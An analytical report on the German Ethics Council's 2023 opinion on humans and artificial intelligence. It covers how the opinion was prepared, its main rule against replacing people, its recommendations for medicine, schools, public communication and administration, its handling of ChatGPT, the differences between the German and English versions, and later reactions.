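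Schlögl-Flierl then remarked that nobody had considered whether AI itself could be responsible. Von Luxburg said the question made her hair stand on end. She argued that AI cannot be responsible because it is not a person, although the people who choose its data and tests can be. Augsberg, a lawyer, asked whether she really wanted to put it so radically, since philosophers were discussing gradual transitions. She answered that for now AI was simply an algorithm to her, and she doubted that treating a self-driving car as a legal person would settle who was to blame for an accident. Bethge agreed that AI was only a tool at present, but expected that machines could learn to make better and worse choices.

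Here the Council sided with von Luxburg, again with a more general argument. It argued that only natural persons who act on purpose can bear moral responsibility, and that giving machines the status of persons would not be appropriate now or in the foreseeable future.

The opinion also contains several ideas that Council members, not the experts, had voiced at the hearing. It defines responsibility by almost the same list of relations that Schlögl-Flierl gave in her question. It distinguishes convergent thinking, which finds the one best solution, from divergent thinking, which finds several, as Kruse had done when he questioned Bethge. The Council could have found these established concepts elsewhere, but the overlap suggests that members used the hearing partly to try out views they already held.

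### Did the Council consult anyone else?

This was probably the only hearing that the Council held for the opinion. Its annual report for 2021 lists no other hearing for the working group, and its account of 2022 describes more debate among members in the plenary. In the introduction to the summary, the Council mentions no hearing, thanks no outside experts and refers to no commissioned study. The only external expert it lists is Gethmann.

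Buyx introduced the event as the working group's hearing, "today" on technical expertise, which could mean that she expected other hearings on different subjects. The group could also have invited experts to its closed meetings without the public knowing.

The Council may have written about schools, public communication and public administration without formally hearing anyone from those fields. Members had raised the idea of consulting more widely. Lob-Hüdepohl asked Schultz whether the people for whom she develops technology help to shape her research, and she described a workshop with older people. Grunwald recalled the public dialogues on nanotechnology in Germany and Austria around 2003 and 2004, which he thought had won a lot of trust. There is no sign that the Council organised anything similar for this opinion.

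The evidence from the hearing was also two years old when the Council published its opinion. The Council names ChatGPT in the summary as an example of what AI can do, but there is no record that it invited an expert to explain ChatGPT.

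## What was published on 20 March 2023, and in which languages?

On Monday 20 March 2023 the Council published its opinion in German, as a full text and a short version. It published only a press release in English that day. An English summary followed later, probably in 2024, and in July 2026 the Council was still promising a full translation.

### The press conference

Buyx, Nida-Rümelin and Simon presented the opinion in the building of the Federal Press Conference in Berlin. Buyx opened and later spoke about medicine. Nida-Rümelin covered the philosophical foundations, schools and public communication. Simon covered the relations between people and technology, public administration and the themes common to all the fields. This division of topics is not evidence that each speaker wrote the matching chapters. The Council may have matched speakers to subjects they knew well, and none of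 the three credited a chapter to anyone in their prepared statements.

Buyx summed up the result in one rule: the use of AI must extend human flourishing, authorship and options for action, not reduce them, and AI must not replace human beings. The Council uses "authorship" (*Autorschaft*) to mean that people originate their own actions and lives and are responsible for them.

The part about replacement is stricter than the opinion. The Council does not object to software taking over some of a teacher's work, and Nida-Rümelin gave vocabulary drills and arithmetic as examples. It rules out complete replacement only where people need to meet in person for the activity to achieve its purpose. Buyx warned reporters that the rule sounds simple but is far from trivial, because each case requires a close look at how far a machine replaces people.

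The speakers were also firmer about the future than the Council was in writing. Buyx asked whether machine intelligence could ever equal human intelligence and whether machines could ever act with full intention, and her short answer was no. In the summary, the German Ethics Council only calls it "questionable" whether a machine could ever reason as people do. Nida-Rümelin told the press that the features of human reason cannot be transferred to machines, but the Council's August newsletter, *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Erweiterung menschlicher Entfaltungsmöglichkeiten einsetzen* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), quotes him as saying that they cannot be transferred "ohne Weiteres" (readily).

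Nida-Rümelin began with a passage from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that nothing observable from outside would ever be an intention. If that is right, better machines cannot settle the question, because we can observe only their behaviour. But nobody can observe another person's intentions from outside either, and Bethge had made a similar objection to Nida-Rümelin at the hearing two years earlier.

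### What the opinion contains

The opinion has three parts, which cover technical and philosophical foundations, four fields of use, and ten themes that cut across the fields. It contains 49 recommendations: nine on medicine, eleven on schools, ten on public communication, nine on public administration and one on each theme.

In the philosophical part, the Council tries to show why software that performs well still lacks reason. It divides practical reason, which guides action, into eight abilities, including empathy, weighing conflicting values, justifying one's judgements and controlling one's impulses. The Council grants that AI may overlap with some of these abilities, but says that in human beings they depend on one another, on a body and on life in a society. It concludes that software does not act or decide and cannot take responsibility. According to Nida-Rümelin, the Council writes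 *Künstliche Intelligenz* with a capital K throughout for the same reason, treating it as a proper name rather than a description.

One of the opinion's arguments is weaker than the rest. It relies on the philosopher John Searle's story of a person in a sealed room who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing the language. The Council infers that whoever wrote the instructions is the one who knows Chinese. That inference fits a program written by hand, but as the Council itself explains, a machine-learning system builds its own model from data, so nobody has written the instructions in the same sense.

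The Council is less opposed to AI in its recommendations than the slogan about replacement might suggest. It wants all relevant patients to have access to an AI application when careful studies show that it is better than conventional treatment. It also wants pupils to be able to use AI tools to study on their own. But it holds that even a severe staff shortage would not justify replacing doctors or teachers entirely.

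On public communication, the Council worries that platforms choose what people see to keep them looking at advertisements. It wants independent researchers to have access to the platforms' data, and it suggests considering a public European alternative, perhaps run by a foundation to keep it independent of the state. Some members also wanted to extend the media-law rules on plurality, neutrality and objectivity to news services on platforms. The Council was divided on this, as it was on monitoring pupils' attention, and it does not name the members on either side in the summary.

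The first four cross-cutting themes are about what AI does to people's options: whether it extends them, how far to trust its predictions, what happens to individuals when it sorts them into statistical groups, and which skills people lose. Two more cover privacy and surveillance, and the use of data for the common good. The other four are dependence on digital infrastructure, misuse and hard-to-reverse decisions, discrimination, and transparency. The Council sets its clearest limit on delegation under the theme of prediction, where it says that any technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is both able and obliged to take responsibility.

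### How the test works

The Council judges each use of AI in terms of replacement, expansion and diminishment. It asks how much of a human activity the software takes over, and then whose room to act grows or shrinks as a result.

Child protection is one of its examples from public administration. Suppose that a youth welfare office uses software to estimate whether a child is in danger at home. The software only advises, so on paper it replaces a small part of the social worker's job. Applied to the people involved, the test gives roughly this:

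| Who | What they may gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker | Data to support or correct an intuitive judgement | Real control over the decision, if accepting the software's advice becomes a habit |
| Child | Protection, if the software helps to spot a danger | Protection, if the software wrongly reports that all is well |
| Parents | Consistent treatment, less dependent on one official's prejudices | A fair hearing, if biased data mark them out as a risk |

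Simon used crime as an example to give a reason for caution about the parents. Even if software calculates a 99 per cent chance that someone will offend, she argued, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the other one per cent.

The Council would probably not reject this software, since it considers such systems justified in principle when they give decisions a sounder basis. But it would require the office to make it difficult for staff to accept a recommendation without examining it, to let the family inspect the decision and object to it, and to keep assessing the situation with them. The Council thinks this contact is valuable in itself. When people discuss what help they need, they can find that they are able to change something, and without that experience even material help may have little lasting effect.

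The test is better for identifying who is affected than for deciding what to do when one person gains and another loses. To guide those decisions, the Council says that vulnerable groups deserve particular attention and that German law protects some rights of the person unconditionally, even when infringing them would be useful. Within those limits, people can apply the test conscientiously and still disagree, as the Council's members did about monitoring pupils.

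### What changed from the plan of 2020

Medicine, communication and education, all fields the Council had named in 2020, became chapters. Democracy did not get its own chapter. The Council covers it mainly in the chapter on public communication, which discusses false news, political advertising and the tone of debate. The Council also added public administration as a new field.

The Council does not explain the change, saying only that it chose fields that differ in how widely people use AI, and in which some people have much more power than others. Administration fits the second criterion very well, because people often cannot avoid a public authority the way they can leave a social network. The chapter on administration also gave the Council another way to write about democracy, by discussing the fear of an "algocracy", in which software rules over people. The 2020 list was not complete,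 so the Council may have had administration in mind from the start.

The Council answered some of the four questions of 2020 more fully than others. It discussed at length how humans and machines differ, and which concepts matter in judging them. Among those concepts, "action" replaces autonomy as a main heading in the finished text, which suits an argument about whether machines can act at all. The social, cultural and historical foundations get much less space, at least in the summary. It briefly covers the history from Greek myth to Alan Turing and the "AI winters", when disappointed funders cut their support, and later contrasts theories in which society shapes technology with theories in which technology shapes society.

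### Where ChatGPT came in

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the Council had almost finished its work. At a web event on 13 December 2023, transcribed in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023) ("AI in the Classroom"), Simon said that the Council had completed its work on the substance in November 2022. Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, another member of the working group, said at the same event that ChatGPT was "not yet in view".

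That is not quite true of the published text. In the chapter on schools, the Council discusses the "current debates" about ChatGPT. It says that people first asked how to set fair examinations when pupils might hand in homework written by a chatbot, and argues that the real question is what education is for and which skills pupils still need. The Council must therefore still have been editing the text after ChatGPT's release in November, although Simon's date makes a vote in late 2022 somewhat more plausible than it appears from the annual reports.

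Simon places the request for the opinion in March 2020, not October, and attributes it to the parliamentary groups as well as to Schäuble. She says the Council set up the working group in August. Both dates for the request could be right if Schäuble first raised the subject informally, perhaps at his dinner on 9 March. In that case, the Council began preparing before he formally asked. But Simon cited no document and was apparently speaking from memory more than three years later, so she may have been mistaken.

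The late addition changed little. The Council mentions ChatGPT only once in the summary and in none of the 49 recommendations. For schools, the Council had mainly examined tutoring programs, telepresence robots for pupils who cannot attend, and the analysis of classroom data, none of which is a general chatbot that pupils can use at home for any subject.

ChatGPT was much more prominent when the Council introduced the opinion. Buyx mentioned it in her second sentence to the press, though she added that algorithms had been part of everyday life for much longer. Nida-Rümelin repeated the point about the purpose of education. The flyer, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), opens with ChatGPT and prints a poem the chatbot wrote about the opinion. The poem states the central rule correctly but uses made-up words such as "Internetzinden" to rhyme, and the Council remarks that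 ChatGPT's poetic abilities could still be improved. The press release does not mention ChatGPT.

In the August newsletter, Buyx admitted she had not expected ChatGPT to enter everyday life with such force. She also described generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, as one of many forms of AI the Council had considered. Gräb-Schmidt's account is more candid and fits the recommendations better.

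### The German and English versions

The Council and others have given different lengths and dates for the opinion, mainly because it exists in several versions:

- **Full text, German (PDF).** Landgraf (2023), in *We insist that people continue to have the last word*, puts it at 287 pages, which agrees with Simon's "almost 300".
- **Printed book, German.** The German National Library records the book, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), as having 402 pages. It is only 21 centimetres tall, so the likeliest explanation for the extra pages is that each holds less text.
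- **Short version, German.** This is the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) in condensed form, with the date 20 March 2023 and a copyright line of the same year.
- **Executive summary and recommendations, English.** Noah Harley translated it. The cover also bears the date 20 March 2023, but the copyright line is from 2024.

The date on the English cover is almost certainly the publication date of the German original. In its English press release of 20 March, the German Ethics Council (2023) referred readers to the German text and promised a translation "in due course". It did not mention an English summary, and surely would have if one had been ready. The copyright line suggests that the translation came out in 2024, but the month is unknown.

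In July 2026, more than three years later, the German Ethics Council was still saying on its English web page for the opinion that the full translation would come "in due course". There is no sign that it has appeared since.

The English summary sometimes differs from the German. It corrects the wrong date for the opinion on care robots, and another difference affects the argument. In German, the Council writes that even specialists who can see all the code usually cannot follow a trained system's strategies "auf Anhieb" (straight away). In English, the strategies are "not fully comprehensible" to them. The German wording leaves more hope that experts could eventually explain such a system, so it is further from the view of von Luxburg, who had told the Council that every explanation distorts.

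The English text also contains the puzzling statement that complex systems could conceivably "harbour an explicit intention to discriminate". Taken literally, this contradicts the Council's claim that machines have no intentions. It presumably means that a developer could hide such an intention in a system.

The central rule changes slightly in translation. Buyx said that AI must not replace human beings, while the English press release quotes her as saying that AI "must not be used to replace people". The English wording suits the opinion better because it places the duty on the people who use AI.

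### First reactions and follow-up

Two days after the press conference, the Malaysian newspaper The Star published *German Ethics Council* (2023), which began with the Council's call for "strict limits" on AI. That was half of the Council's message, and the other half was that AI should be used more widely where it demonstrably helps people. A picture caption in the report mentioned the Council's support for AI in medicine.

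Landgraf's statement for the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was favourable, but it quoted Grunwald, who had helped to write the opinion. The IDW, the professional institute of Germany's auditors, was more independent and also welcomed the opinion, according to the headline of PwC's notice, *IDW begrüßt Auffassung des Deutschen Ethikrats zum Verhältnis von Mensch und KI*. The notice is undated, so the IDW may not have been among the first to react.

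Independent criticism from the first weeks is harder to document. The clearest criticism on record came from the Council's own members, at the web event of December 2023. Simon acknowledged that the Council had perhaps not examined large language models in depth, and said that lawmakers working on AI had been similarly unprepared. She then described a "threefold deception", in which people may not realise they are talking to a machine, may credit it with understanding it lacks, and may believe the false texts and pictures it produces. She thought the problems the opinion covered, such as bias and lack of transparency, remained just as relevant.

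More than 1,000 people watched the event online, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat. The event gave the Council a technical explanation of ChatGPT, which its 2021 hearing could not have included. Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, had a language model complete the words "Angela Merkel flew to". The model added "China" on the first attempt and "Jerusalem" on the second. Weßels wanted to show that it had learned to continue a text plausibly, not to look up facts. The Council held another web event on 5 June 2024.

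The opinion reached parliament again on 11 March 2024, at a hearing of the Bundestag's subcommittee on global health. In *Ethik und Datenschutz im Kontext von KI und Digital Health*, Lob-Hüdepohl (2024) based his answers to the subcommittee's questions mainly on the Council's opinions on big data, care robots and AI. He was a member of the Council but had not belonged to the AI working group. His statement shows that the opinion was useful in advising members of parliament, but not that it changed any law. No later use in parliament is documented up to 2026.

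In 2026 the Council returned to one of the opinion's subjects, with recommendations on protecting minors online. It judged the platforms' existing safeguards inadequate and discussed whether bans like Australia's, which keeps under-16s off social media, are effective (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026). In 2023 the Council had also wanted stricter rules for platforms, but its ten recommendations on public communication included no age limit.
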